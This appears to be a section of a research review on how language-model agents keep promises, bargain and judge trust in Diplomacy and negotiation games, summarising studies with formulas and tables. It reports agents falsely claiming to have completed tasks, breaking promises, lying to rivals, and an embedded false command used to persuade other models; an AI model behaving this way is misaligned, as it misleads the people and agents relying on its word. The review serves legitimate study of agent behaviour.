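In psychology, prospective memory is the ability to carry out an intention at the right later moment. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests it in a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary activity, such as making coffee, and decides whether any of its 81 pending tasks is due. A task may depend on a time, an event or information the agent must look up. Some tasks change or disappear during the week.

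Liu and Gabriel penalise both missed tasks and false alarms, using a score called F1:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of due tasks the agent carries out, FP is the number of actions it takes when they are not due, and FN is the number of due tasks it misses. An agent that carries out 6 of 10 due tasks and takes 2 actions when they are not due scores 12 / (12 + 2 + 4), or 67 per cent.

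Eight models averaged 65.1 per cent in the best of eight set-ups, which let the agent schedule its own reminders to check for information. GPT-5.4 scored 79.1 per cent in that set-up. Tasks that carried over from one day to another were harder. On average, the models completed no more than half of these in any set-up, and no more than half of the tasks that changed after the agent first received them.

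A running to-do list raised the average score only from 60.0 to 62.8 per cent. It cut false alarms from 199 to 134, but the completion rate for tasks from an earlier day fell from 44.6 to 37.5 per cent. Each model had only seven such tasks, so the drop may be due to chance. Still, the result suggests that listing promises in a Diplomacy agent's notes might not be enough to make the agent keep them.

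In *TriggerBench* (2026), models scored almost perfectly when asked to retrieve information, even from about 100,000 tokens of text, but did much worse when they had to act on it unprompted. So a Diplomacy agent that can repeat its promise when a researcher asks may still have failed to recall it when writing its orders.

*PM-Bench* is a limited guide to Diplomacy because many of its hardest tasks require the agent to check its email or another source to learn that they are due, whereas the Duffy harness supplies the board every turn. However, a promise of support for next autumn poses the same problem as a *PM-Bench* task scheduled for a later day, and giving the support a season early would be a false alarm.

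### Promises that nobody could keep

Agents sometimes make promises they have no way to keep. For example, a chatbot may offer to send a reminder tomorrow, but it can't do so if it cannot run again until the user writes. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) call such a promise an empty commitment. They also look for promises that the agent could keep but never sets up, such as when it promises a reminder but doesn't call the scheduling tool.

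Models received 293 requests for later action. With no tools and no information about when they could run, four small open models made an empty promise or falsely claimed to have done the task in 45.9 per cent of responses. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4 per cent, although it judged its own replies. When tools were available, every model sometimes promised an action without making the necessary tool call. Telling the small models the facts about their situation nearly halved their failures when they had no tools, but did not help when they had a scheduler.

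In Diplomacy, a program could use the board alone to find promises that are impossible to keep and exclude them from the count of possible betrayals. For example, France cannot keep a promise that its army in Paris will support an attack on Belgium this turn, because Paris does not border Belgium. A promise that France leaves out of its summary would be the counterpart of the missing tool call.

### A record for sorting each broken promise

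A Diplomacy study could combine these methods. It would need the exact promise, including its conditions and the turn when it falls due, and all later messages about it. It would also need the model's private intention before each round of messages, the complete prompt for its orders, and every order it attempted, including those the engine rejected. Researchers could then apply the following tests in order and stop at the first that fits.

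| What the record contains | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The partner released France, or the promise's condition never came about | Not broken |
| No legal order could have kept the promise when France made it | Empty |
| France tried to keep it, but wrote an invalid or mistaken order | Botched |
| A note from before the message already plans a different order | Planned |
| France weighed the promise against later news and chose otherwise | Revised |
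| Replays usually keep the promise once researchers restore it to the prompt | Forgotten |
| None of these | Unexplained |

The study would have to check standing promises every turn until they expire. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) provides a template from interactive fiction, where it checks for contradictions of established facts after each of up to 100 turns. Asking agents for their private intentions may encourage lying, so some games should leave the question out for comparison.

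Testing whether a model forgot a promise requires replaying the same turn with the original prompt and with the missing promise restored. If France kept the promise in 20 of 120 replays with the original prompt and in 100 of 120 with the promise restored, the omission would explain most of the failure. Restoring the promise can also act as an instruction to keep it, so another set of replays should include both the promise and a note that France is free to break it. Duffy and colleagues report that 120 replays of a single phase cost less than 10 dollars.

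The unexplained breaks would still need sorting, using the same forward replays that can identify a myopic move. If they usually help France, they fit an agent that tries to win without writing down its reasons. If they bring no gain on average, even though France had the promise in view and could easily have kept it, they fit an agent with no lasting goal.

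## Whether agents look beyond the next offer in bargaining

Researchers who set up a bargaining game can calculate how much an agent gives up with each offer, whereas it takes many replays to show that a move in Diplomacy gained an agent nothing. Experiments in which agents bargain over several issues also test whether an agent thinks ahead, because a concession on one issue is worth most when the agent uses it to gain something on another.

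### Trading one issue for another

Suppose a seller and a buyer must agree on a price and a delivery date. For the seller, getting its way is worth 80 points on price and 20 on the date. For the buyer, these values are reversed. If they split both issues evenly, each gets 50 points, but if the seller gets its price and the buyer gets its date, each gets 80.

Neither side knows the other's values at first, so a far-sighted seller makes offers that help to reveal them.

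| Step | Offer | Seller's points | Buyer's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The seller asks for its price and offers to split the difference on the date | 90 | 40 |
| 2 | The buyer asks for its date and offers to split the difference on price | 40 | 90 |
| 3 | The seller offers the buyer's date on condition that it gets its own price | 80 | 80 |

The buyer's counter-offer suggests that it would rather concede on price than on the date. The third offer then gives the seller only 10 points fewer than its first offer did, and gives the buyer 40 more. If they had met halfway between their first two offers on each issue, each would have got 65 points.

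The condition in the third offer is essential. If the seller grants the date without it while the price is still split, the seller gets 40 points and the buyer gets 90. The buyer would then lose 10 points by conceding the rest of the price, and the seller has nothing left to offer in return. To an agent that considers one offer at a time, conceding the date looks like a small loss of 10 points, even though the seller could have traded that concession for 40 points on price.

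### Knowing what the other side wants

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested a larger version of this problem. Two copies of Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, model, warranty and delivery date. Each agent had its own randomly drawn priorities. In some runs, one or both agents received a ranked list of what the other side wanted, with advice to demand something in return for every concession.

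The researchers ran 100 negotiations per condition and repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. In the table, 0 is the point at which an agent would walk away and 1 is its ideal deal.

| Who had the list | Qwen3: buyer / seller | DeepSeek-R1: buyer / seller |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 / 0.446 | 0.640 / 0.411 |
| Buyer | 0.666 / 0.440 | 0.627 / 0.448 |
| Seller | 0.719 / 0.402 | 0.710 / 0.395 |
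| Both | 0.729 / 0.419 | 0.681 / 0.440 |

When only the seller knew what the other side wanted, the buyer benefited. With Qwen3, the buyer's gain of 0.069 is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. The seller's loss of 0.044 is less than twice its standard error, so it could be chance, but there is no sign that the information helped the seller.

The informed agents took in the list. By the middle of a negotiation, they identified the other side's main priorities in their written reasoning with over 70 per cent accuracy. This is weak evidence that they could infer those priorities, since the answers were in the prompt, but agents without the list also did better than chance.

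To find out what the agents did with this knowledge, Cosentino and colleagues calculated two quantities for each new offer:

c = Σ max(0, d_f × Δ_f)

g = (1/K) × Σ sign(θ_k) × Δ_k

The first, c, measures concessions. Δ_f is the change in the offer on term f, and d_f is +1 or −1 depending on which direction the agent believes the other side prefers. The second, g, measures the average movement on the agent's K most important terms, where the sign of the weight θ_k gives the direction the agent prefers. In the two-issue example, if the seller starts from an even split and only its top priority counts (K = 1), conceding the date and getting nothing in return gives c = 0.5 and g = 0, while trading the date for the price gives 0.5 for both.

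When the agents made concessions, g was usually near zero or negative. In runs where only one side had the list, that side tended to get the least in return. Because g covers a single turn, it doesn't measure later gains from a concession, but the final deals show no such gains either. Sellers that gave up their preferred car model or interior got almost the same price as sellers that got the one they wanted, with an average difference of less than $1,000.

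The final price also depended little on how much either side cared about price. In 123 negotiations over a sedan, it closely followed the first price either agent named. Cosentino and colleagues did not assign the opening prices at random, so they can't prove the opening caused the result. However, if agents that cared more about price had opened more aggressively, their priorities should also have predicted the final price, and they did so only weakly.

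Forgetting probably doesn't explain these results, because the prompt for each turn contained the whole conversation and the current offer. To test whether the agents just needed help setting out a trade, the researchers required both agents to name a term to concede, a term to demand in return and a complete package before each offer. Individual offers then looked more strategic, but the deals did not improve. The researchers measured how far each deal was from the nearest one that neither side could improve without hurting the other. For informed agents, the average distance was 0.053 without this requirement and 0.058 with it.

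In one example of the problem, the buyer offered a 15 per cent down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance, and the seller replied by offering accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Both proposals were sensible trades, but the second reversed the change in the allowance that the first had proposed.

The failure rate of negotiations between informed agents also rose with the form, from 13 to 20 per cent. Chance could explain this, since negotiations with neither the list nor the form failed 13 per cent of the time in one experiment and 5 per cent in the other, although the conditions seem to have been identical.

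The prompts may have caused some of the free concessions. They told agents that "making a deal is important" and, in later turns, told them to converge. But informed agents also had an explicit instruction never to give concessions for free. Running the same negotiations without the pressure to agree would show how much of the conceding came from that pressure.

### The cost of delay

An agent that looks ahead should also settle quickly when delay sharply reduces a deal's value. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, measured this in a supply deal. The seller makes a product for 30 a unit, and the buyer resells it for 60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. They have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Each extra round multiplies a deal's value to each side by that side's discount factor, which ranges from 0.4 to 0.9.

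For comparison, Liang and Xu calculated a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side makes its best offer given its beliefs and revises those beliefs after every action by the other side. If the seller opens, a buyer with high demand accepts the offer, while a buyer with low demand makes a counter-offer and the two sides settle in round two. If the buyer opens, its offer reveals its demand and they settle immediately. On average, they settle in 1.25 rounds.

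The nine models negotiated against copies of themselves 2,160 times. The flagship group consists of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. The middle group has smaller models from the same companies, and the baseline group has older ones.

| Group | Agreements | Rounds | Share of surplus, ignoring delay | Share of surplus after delay | Deals at a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% | None |
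| Flagship | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Middle | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Baseline | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |

The most capable models found better deals but took longer to reach them, and the delay cancelled out their advantage. Qwen3-Max's deals were worth 98.7 per cent of the possible surplus, but they took 3.75 rounds on average to reach, and the delay reduced their value to 50.8 per cent, less than any baseline model achieved.

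The agents negotiated for fewer rounds when delay reduced the deal's value more steeply. They took an average of 3.39 rounds when both sides had a discount factor of 0.9, and 2.63 when the buyer's was 0.4. They still waited far too long, because at 0.4 each extra round cuts the deal's value to the buyer by 60 per cent. In a separate test, a larger reasoning budget shortened GPT-5.2's negotiations without changing the undiscounted value of its deals.

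The sellers' opening offers suggest why the agents were slow. Sellers proposed about 60 units on average, halfway between the two levels of demand, which suits neither kind of buyer. Liang and Xu conclude that the agents recognise the structure of the problem but choose a simple compromise over the equilibrium's two-step plan. The average alone does not establish this, since a mix of offers near 80 and near 40 could produce the same figure.

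Poor arithmetic explains most of the loss-making deals. In 79 per cent of them, the buyer agreed to pay more than its expected revenue. Suppose a seller offers 60 units for 2,700. A buyer with average demand of 40 can expect to sell just under 40 of them for about 2,400, a loss of around 300. If it assumes that it will sell all 60, it will expect 3,600 and accept. One side made a loss in 36.2 per cent of GPT-4o-mini negotiations and 20.0 per cent of Qwen2.5-14B negotiations. These were the only two models without reasoning training, and the rate for each of the other seven was at most 2.9 per cent.

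### The shape of concessions

How an agent spaces its concessions also matters. If a buyer raises its bid by the same amount every turn, the seller learns that waiting pays. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, compared the concessions of humans and language models in the sale of a house. The seller's private valuation was $225,000 and the buyer's was $235,000, so an even split would be $230,000. They fitted a curve to each side's offers:

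y(x) = d + b × tanh(ax − c)

Here x is the turn and y is the offer. The offers follow an S-shaped curve centred on d, with a total range of 2|b|. The size of a sets how quickly the offers change, and c sets when they change. The steep part of the curve lasts about 1.32/|a| turns. The researchers' rigidity index, 1 − 1.32/(|a|T), is the share of the T turns outside the steep part.

Human buyers had an index of 0.64 over an average of 5.6 turns, so they made most of their concessions within about two turns. GPT-4.1-mini's buyers had an index of 0.008, meaning they conceded steadily throughout. These figures are rough, because a curve with four parameters can fit five or six offers closely whatever the negotiator's strategy.

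The final prices are more reliable evidence. Humans settled at a median of $230,000. Over 100 negotiations per model, two of the four small OpenAI models settled at $225,000, where the seller gains nothing, and the others at $226,300 and $228,500. Sellers on three of the models often revealed their lowest acceptable price early, against their instructions. This helps explain the low prices, but two models also settled at $225,000 when they could exchange only numbers. That figure is a round $10,000 below the buyer's valuation, so buyers may have chosen it without information about the seller's limit.

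Shah and colleagues then gave one or both sides more time pressure or a better or worse alternative to a deal. With full information about the house, GPT-4o-mini's median price stayed at $225,000 in all six scenarios, whichever side was stronger. GPT-4.1-nano settled at or near $235,000 in all six. A bargainer that thinks about what happens if talks fail should respond to these differences.

In a tournament Bergemann and colleagues ran between five models, the stronger models used concessions more effectively. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its lowest acceptable price, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then gave up an average of 55 per cent of its remaining margin each round. At that rate, a seller with a lowest acceptable price of 100 would ask for 304, then 192, then 141, so its second offer would be close to the others' first. o3 won 77 per cent of the surplus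 as a seller and had the highest deal rates in both roles.

Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, yet it closed the fewest deals of any buyer and won only 24 per cent of the surplus. All the models' prompts included advice on opening high and pacing concessions, so o3 may simply have followed that advice better.

### Concessions in a trading game

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with 216 people in a game that requires planning over several trades. Each game had three players, who were either all people or all copies of one kind of agent. They started with ten chips of each colour and proposed nine trades in total. Every player valued green chips at $0.50, but each had private values between $0.10 and $1.00 for the other colours.

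In the version with three colours, GPT-4o achieved 62 per cent of the highest possible total gain and humans 59 per cent. Humans tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, while GPT-4o often offered more than it asked for. Other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted these offers. Some of GPT-4o's proposals would have left it worse off. The total gain does not reflect this generosity, because a chip that one player gives away still adds to the group's gain if the recipient values it more.

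GPT-4o also often traded early and then lacked the chips for a better trade. In one example, a player valued blue chips at $0.30 and red chips at $0.10. It swapped nine red chips for nine blue ones and gained $1.80. On the next turn, another player offered ten blue chips for ten red ones, which would have gained the first player $2.00, but it had only one red chip left. Qian and colleagues call this "forced regret". A player can't know which offers will come, so a single case may be bad luck, but frequent cases suggest that the agent undervalues keeping chips for later trades.

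Failing to look ahead is unlikely to be the main reason GPT-4o fell short of the maximum, however. The researchers also built simple Bayesian agents that never plan beyond the current trade, and these achieved 74 to 80 per cent of the maximum, more than any other group. The agents estimate the other players' values from their past decisions, then choose the trade with the highest expected gain. For example, they prefer a trade worth $2.50 with a 50 per cent chance of acceptance (an expected gain of $1.25) to one worth $1 with a 90 per cent chance ($0.90).

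A selfish but short-sighted agent would also never propose a trade that immediately costs it money. GPT-4o did propose such trades, so it must have been generous, made an arithmetic mistake or planned to gain later. Qian and colleagues suggest that training on cooperative conversations contributes to the generosity, but they did not test this.

### What training changes

Two bargaining failures probably have different causes if further training on bargaining removes one and leaves the other. Bergemann and colleagues first fine-tuned two small Qwen3 models on negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1. This roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus, but they closed fewer deals. The researchers then trained the models against GPT-4.1 with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results. The models closed more deals than they had after fine-tuning but lost some of their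 gains in surplus.

Bergemann and colleagues attribute this trade-off to the reward, which was the same for sensibly walking away as for accepting a bad deal. About a third of their scenarios had no price that both sides should accept, so an agent that always tries to close a deal will do badly in those.

A second experiment distinguishes the failures more clearly. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B to sell a product to one of three buyers. The buyers had hidden budgets of roughly 50 per cent, 75 per cent and slightly over 100 per cent of the list price, but all opened with offers of 25 to 30 per cent. The seller could not send enough messages to bargain fully with all three, so it had to choose which buyers to focus on.

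The seller received a reward only at the end:

Reward = (deal price − cost) / (list price − cost), up to a maximum of 1

The agent got 0 if there was no deal and −1 if it broke a rule, such as by offering or accepting a price below cost. Its behavior changed in three phases over 72 training updates.

| Updates | Main change | Share of surplus in completed deals |
|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | Games ending in an offer below cost fell from about 25% to 0.5% | Stayed near 5% |
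| 12–30 | Games ending in a deal rose from about 46% to 62% | Still low, at most about 15% |
| 30–72 | Deals with the highest-budget buyer rose from about 56% to 97% | Rose from about 15% to 68% |

The first phase is the best evidence that poor arithmetic does not explain the low gains. After 12 updates, the seller almost never offered to sell below cost but still made very little profit. In the second phase, it contacted fewer buyers and made a deal with whichever one was closest to agreeing.

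The seller earned much more only when it began to contact more buyers again and use early messages to find out who would pay most. A far-sighted seller should send such messages even though they bring no immediate gain. On products it had not seen in training, the trained seller also earned more than two much larger models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi-K2.6.

The model may have learned a routine instead of a general ability to plan. In a printed example, the seller answers the first two buyers it contacts by insisting on the list price, then sees how they respond. A seller that followed a fixed rule of quoting the list price and pursuing the buyer whose bid rises fastest could get similar results. Liu and colleagues report that the seller also did well against new buyer styles and budget ranges, which is some evidence against a narrow routine. A harder test would be a market in which the buyer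 who raises its bid fastest has the lowest budget.

### Short sight or agreeableness

Training also made the seller blunter, so it may have improved because it became less agreeable. Liu and colleagues blame ordinary models' failures on agreeableness, which training on human ratings tends to reward. But an agreeable seller should close many deals, even poor ones. In their games, the highest-budget buyer could always pay at least the list price, so a profitable deal was always possible. At update 12, before the seller had learned to bargain hard, it still failed to close a deal more than half the time.

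A general tendency to please should also appear whether the model is buying or selling. In negotiations between flagship models, however, Liang and Xu found that Qwen3-Max kept only 27 per cent of the surplus on average as a seller but won 61 per cent as a buyer against Gemini 3 Pro. In the car negotiations, Qwen3 sellers also moved towards what buyers wanted, while Qwen3 buyers resisted what sellers wanted. The models may be imitating obliging shopkeepers and demanding customers. But DeepSeek-R1 was accommodating on both sides, which fits a general tendency to please better.

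The two-issue example could distinguish between these explanations if a simple program played the buyer. The program would reject the first two offers regardless of their terms, and each rejection would reveal which issue was worth more to the buyer. After that, it would accept any offer worth at least 60 points to the buyer. The seller would be told these rules in advance and given a calculator that showed each offer's value to the seller in points, to rule out arithmetic errors.

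A far-sighted seller would use its first two offers to learn the buyer's priorities and then concede on the date in return for a better price, while a short-sighted one would learn nothing from those offers and have to guess. To test for agreeableness, researchers could run the same game twice, describing the buyer as a program in one version and as a friendly customer in the other. If the seller conceded more to the customer than to the program, the extra concessions would reflect agreeableness.

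## Whether agents trust other players too readily

If training makes an agent too agreeable, it may lose money as a seller. In Diplomacy, it may lose territory by believing promises of peace from a neighbour that is about to attack. But it can't simply trust nobody, because it needs other players' support to win ground against equal forces. Whether its trust is naive depends on what it had reason to expect.

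### When to believe a promise

Suppose one French army guards the border with Germany, and Germany promises not to attack. If France believes this, it can use the army elsewhere and gain G supply centres, but it will lose L centres if Germany attacks. If p is the probability that Germany keeps its promise, France gains on average by moving the army when

p × G > (1 − p) × L, or p > L / (G + L)

With G = 1 and L = 2, France should move the army only if Germany is more than 67 per cent likely to keep its word.

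France can estimate p by working out what Germany would gain from an attack. Germany's promise is believable while the alliance is worth more to Germany over the remaining years than the centres it could seize, which is the same comparison France uses to decide when to turn on England. After that, France should keep the army at home, however friendly Germany's messages are. France's own choice also affects what Germany could gain, because Germany can take the centres easily only if the army leaves.

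Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023) point out in *Welfare Diplomacy* that players cannot cooperate indefinitely in a game with a single winner unless they are playing for a draw. But the Diplomacy player Zijlstra explains in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that lies have to be rare to work, because each one makes the other player less trusting. If a player has not lied so far, that is therefore some evidence of its honesty, but mainly in similar situations. In the repeated games that Shi and colleagues ran, the same model broke its word much more often in some games than in others.

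A test for naive trust also has to measure excessive suspicion. *CONSCIENTIA* (2026), a study of agents in a simulated New York, measures the two errors separately. "Gullibility" is the share of adversaries' suggestions that an agent follows, and "over-refusal" is the share of helpful agents' suggestions that it does not follow. An agent that follows every suggestion scores 100 per cent on gullibility and zero on over-refusal. An agent has to score low on both to show that it can tell helpful agents from adversaries.

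### Disarmament in Welfare Diplomacy

Mukobi and colleagues designed a variant of Diplomacy in which all players can do well at once. Each winter, a player receives points equal to its supply centres minus its units. If France has six centres, for example, it earns four points that year with two units and none with six. The game ends after a fixed number of years instead of when someone holds 18 centres. There is no winner, and each player tries to earn as many points as possible.

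Players therefore gain by disarming, but an unarmed player is easy to rob, so trust is rational in this game only when a threat of punishment backs it. Mukobi and colleagues proved that, on a simplified board with at least six players, an agreement to disarm can be stable if the others would retaliate against anyone who broke it. The exception is an agreement to disarm two years before the end, which leaves too little time to retaliate.

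In games among seven copies of the same model, GPT-4 and Claude 2 earned high joint welfare, calculated as the geometric mean of the players' points per year. Many of the other models did no better than players who chose their orders at random.

The researchers tested whether this peace could survive cheating by replacing one or two of the players with exploiters. An exploiter played like GPT-4 until either the other players had ten or fewer units or three years had passed. It then switched to a program that other researchers had trained to play Diplomacy without messages, and began seizing centres. Once it had more than ten centres, or only two years remained, it disarmed again to collect points.

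Mukobi and colleagues found that a single exploiter could profit at the expense of the other players, whom they call "extremely dovish and credulous". These players disarmed even beside clearly aggressive neighbours, failed to coordinate a defence, and still attributed peaceful motives to the exploiters long after the attacks began.

The scoring rewards disarming, so disarming was not naive in itself. Continuing to disarm during an attack was much harder to justify, although some of the losses may have come from poor tactics against a specialised program. The attacks were much less effective when they came from language models prompted to exploit the others. The researchers played only one game with each set of exploiters, and newer models have long since replaced the ones they tested.

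GPT-4 agents took centres from one another far more often under the standard rules than in the variant, so their restraint in the variant was at least partly a response to the goal they were given.

### Winning over six enemies

Duffy and colleagues tested how easily an isolated player could win over its rivals. They set up a position in which all six other powers, played by Mistral-Small, regarded Turkey as an enemy. The model playing Turkey (France, according to an appendix) had one phase of negotiation to improve these relationships, using a method the researchers chose. They ran 20 trials of each method with each of several models in this role, and counted a success whenever a power raised its rating of Turkey from "Enemy".

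Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than reason or appeals to empathy and fairness. A false command embedded in the message worked best, although the paper is inconsistent about how large its advantage was. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were the most persuasive models.

If Mistral-Small had weighed Turkey's incentives, a good argument about shared interests should have moved it more than an apology, which is easy to write. The result suggests that Mistral-Small models its rivals poorly or tends to respond to a conciliatory tone. But it usually resisted lies, which succeeded only 11 per cent of the time.

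The experiment also measured how the other powers rated Turkey, not the orders they gave. A power that now rates Turkey "Unfriendly" may still attack it, and one that rates it "Neutral" may have sensibly seen it as a possible ally. To identify naive trust, researchers would need to send the same offer in games where Turkey intends to keep it and in games where its position gives it an obvious reason not to, then check whether the other powers' orders differ. Mistral-Small, a small model, was the only target, so the results may not apply to others.

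### Whether good relations discourage attacks

Trust might also hold a strong player back. Duffy and colleagues noticed that the other powers had much warmer relationships with o3 than with Kimi-K2, after accounting for the size of each model's forces. They suggested that these relationships made o3 reluctant to take its allies' territory. This would explain why o3 led Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points in games without messages but by only 0.65 in games with them.

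If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least 3.1 points without messages about 2 per cent of the time, and a gap of at least 0.65 points with messages about 79 per cent of the time. But the suggestion depends on the difference between the two gaps, which is 2.45 points. The reported probabilities imply standard errors of about 1.3 points without messages and 2.4 with them, so the standard error of the difference is about 2.7 (√(1.3² + 2.4²)). Chance would produce a difference at least this large more than a third of the time.

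Even if the difference is real, it does not show that o3 held back. Negotiation might instead have helped Kimi-K2 find allies, or helped the other powers organise against o3. The explanation also depends on how o3 regarded the other powers, but the friendly ratings were their ratings of o3. In the paper's results, every model except Claude Opus 4 rated the other powers much lower as it gained centres. If o3 did the same, it had fewer allies it might hold back from attacking by the time it was strong enough to attack them, which counts against the explanation.

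A direct test would be to replay turns in which o3 could capture a neighbour's centre, but change o3's private rating of that neighbour from "Ally" to "Neutral". If o3 then attacked more often, the "Ally" rating had made it less likely to attack. Holding back would not necessarily be naive, since a reliable ally can be worth more than one centre.

### Detecting deceptive proposals

In one Diplomacy game, Italy told France that its army in Tyrolia would move to Munich. France believed this and lost first Burgundy and then Marseilles to Germany. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for detecting such lies by estimating who would gain from them. The system translates a message into the orders the sender promises and the orders the sender wants from the recipient. It then uses Cicero's value model to estimate how each player would do if the orders were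 different.

Suppose Italy promises to attack Munich and asks France to move its army out of Burgundy. In the formulas below, the first term in brackets is France's action and the second is Italy's. u_F and u_I are the future rewards France and Italy can expect.

Bait = u_F(agree, keep promise) − u_F(refuse, keep promise)

Switch = u_F(agree, keep promise) − u_F(agree, betray)

Edge = u_I(agree, betray) − u_I(refuse, betray)

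Bait is what France would gain by agreeing if Italy were honest, Switch is what France would lose if Italy betrayed it, and Edge is what Italy would gain from France's mistake. For example, if agreeing is worth 8 to France when Italy is honest and 5 when it isn't, and refusing an honest Italy is worth 7, then Bait is 1 (8 − 7) and Switch is 3 (8 − 5). A proposal is suspicious when all three values are high. A trained classifier uses these values and the wording of the message to classify the proposal as a lie or not.

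Wongkamjan and colleagues tested the system on 1,000 messages from games between humans, who had marked 80 of the messages as lies. It caught 24 per cent of the lies and raised only one false alarm. Most of the lies it missed did not propose specific orders.

They also asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, to judge each message directly. It flagged 55 per cent of the lies and about 45 per cent of the true messages (412 of them), so it could barely tell the two apart. Its prompt included the orders that Cicero predicted, and it often treated a message as deceptive just because the promised orders were different, even though a player can choose among many reasonable orders.

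The comparison favours the specialised system, which was trained on examples of lies, unlike Llama. But Llama's high rate of false alarms is evidence against a general tendency to treat other players' messages as true. A model may label many messages as lies when asked to look for them, yet act as if the same messages were true when choosing orders. Running both tests on the same model and messages would show whether this happens.

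### Frontier models as targets

Tests from 2026 include much stronger models, though in simpler games than Diplomacy. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had agents bargain over goods such as rice and soap. In some games, one side knew both reservation prices, while the other knew only its own and a range for its opponent's. GPT-5.2 rated the less informed side's credulity from 0 to 4, where 2 meant evaluating claims critically and 3 meant tending to trust them.

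The uninformed agents' average credulity scores were between 2.25 and 2.69 for all five models tested, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Their informed opponents regularly misled them, yet the uninformed side got more of the surplus in every case, between 58 and 70 per cent. One passage in the paper contradicts this, but its tables are clear. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think that the informed agents conceded too much when their opponents opened with ambitious offers. When neither side knew the other's price, the credulity scores of the OpenAI and Anthropic models fell below 2.

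*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone et al., 2026) tested eight frontier models in a game where too little trust can lower an agent's score. Four agents each choose one of four rooms, three with food and one "death room". An agent scores 2 points alone in a food room, 1 if it shares with one other agent, 0 if it shares with more, and −1 in the death room. One agent knows which room is deadly, but the others do not know that anyone has this information.

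The informed agent behaved deceptively in 73 per cent of runs, if staying silent counts as deception. It gave an honest warning in 79 of the 392 runs. Agents that challenged the warning or asked for more justification entered the death room twice as often as those that did not.

An agent that believes such a warning avoids losing a point if the warning is true, and if it is false, the agent gives up only one food room and can still choose from the others. By the rule for France's army, the agent should therefore follow even a warning that is fairly unlikely to be true. However, challenging the warning may not have caused the bad choices, because an agent that already preferred the deadly room had more reason to challenge it.

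### Why agents misplace their trust

Training models to be agreeable may contribute to naive trust. It could explain why an apology moved Mistral-Small more than an argument did, and why some models in *PieArena* (2026), a set of negotiation tests, accepted deals worse than no deal. *PieArena* suggests a bias towards closing deals, although several models also made many arithmetic errors. But agreeableness does not explain why the frontier models in *Four Bridges* often challenged honest warnings, since a merely agreeable agent should accept those as readily as lies.

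Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to earn more as a buyer. It got better prices, but its credulity when neither side knew the other's price rose by 0.11 points, and this happened across about ten training runs. If the problem were a weak goal, the training should have made the model examine claims more carefully. The increase is small, and a buyer can earn more just by bidding lower, without judging the seller's claims. Even so, the result suggests that pursuing profit harder does not by itself make an agent less credulous.

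Reasoning ability may not help agents much in judging whether to trust other players. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites earlier studies in which reasoning models were often good at deceiving others but worse at detecting deception.

The best-supported explanation is that agents often fail to act on what they know about their rivals. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five agents play 20 negotiation games in a row, each requiring four votes to pass a deal. One agent's secret goal was for every negotiation to fail. After each game, the others updated their trust ratings of one another and carried only these ratings into the next game.

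In the main setting, 82.5 to 100 per cent of the honest agents' assessments rated the saboteur as the least trustworthy party by the fifth game. The agents made some use of this knowledge, accepting only 15 to 28 per cent of the saboteur's proposals, compared with 48 to 60 per cent of those from honest agents. Having the ratings did not significantly raise the number of deals, even though in every game the four honest agents could have passed a deal without the saboteur.

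Sarker and colleagues then gave Grok 4.1 Fast the same ratings with instructions on how to use them. In games with one hard bargainer among the honest agents, this raised the agreement rate by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points, depending on how the agents had formed their ratings. The instructions did not significantly improve on having no ratings when the ratings were random, so the instructions alone did not produce the gain. In games with two hard bargainers, the gains were only 3.5 to 8 points and could have been due to chance.

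The instructions made little difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though its ratings were the most accurate. Some of its failures may have come from its assigned role, because the hard bargainers were told to hold out for more than their minimum. Others came from mispredicting the vote. In one case, an agent expected the distrusted party to reject a deal and concluded that it would fail "regardless of my vote", although the four honest agents had enough votes to pass it.

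## Whether newer reasoning models are more coherent

Many of the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. Their successors win long games far more often, but it is less clear that they are more coherent. A model can win more because it knows the game better or lies better, and most benchmarks record only who won.

### What a higher score can mean

A higher supply-centre count doesn't establish that a newer model is more coherent, because better tactics or deception can also raise the count. Suppose a new model playing France finishes with five more centres than the model before it. It may have written better support orders, which is better tactics. It may have persuaded England to leave the Channel unguarded and then attacked, which is better deception. Or it may have kept up a four-turn attack on Munich that the older model would have dropped after two, which is better coherence.

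Researchers can measure tactics in no-press games, and deception by replaying turns with and without a false message. To measure coherence, they need the agent's private notes. They could list the intentions in those notes, set aside the ones that the agent had good reason to drop and the ones that it tried but failed to carry out, and calculate how many of the rest it carried out:

Share carried out = C / (N − R − B)

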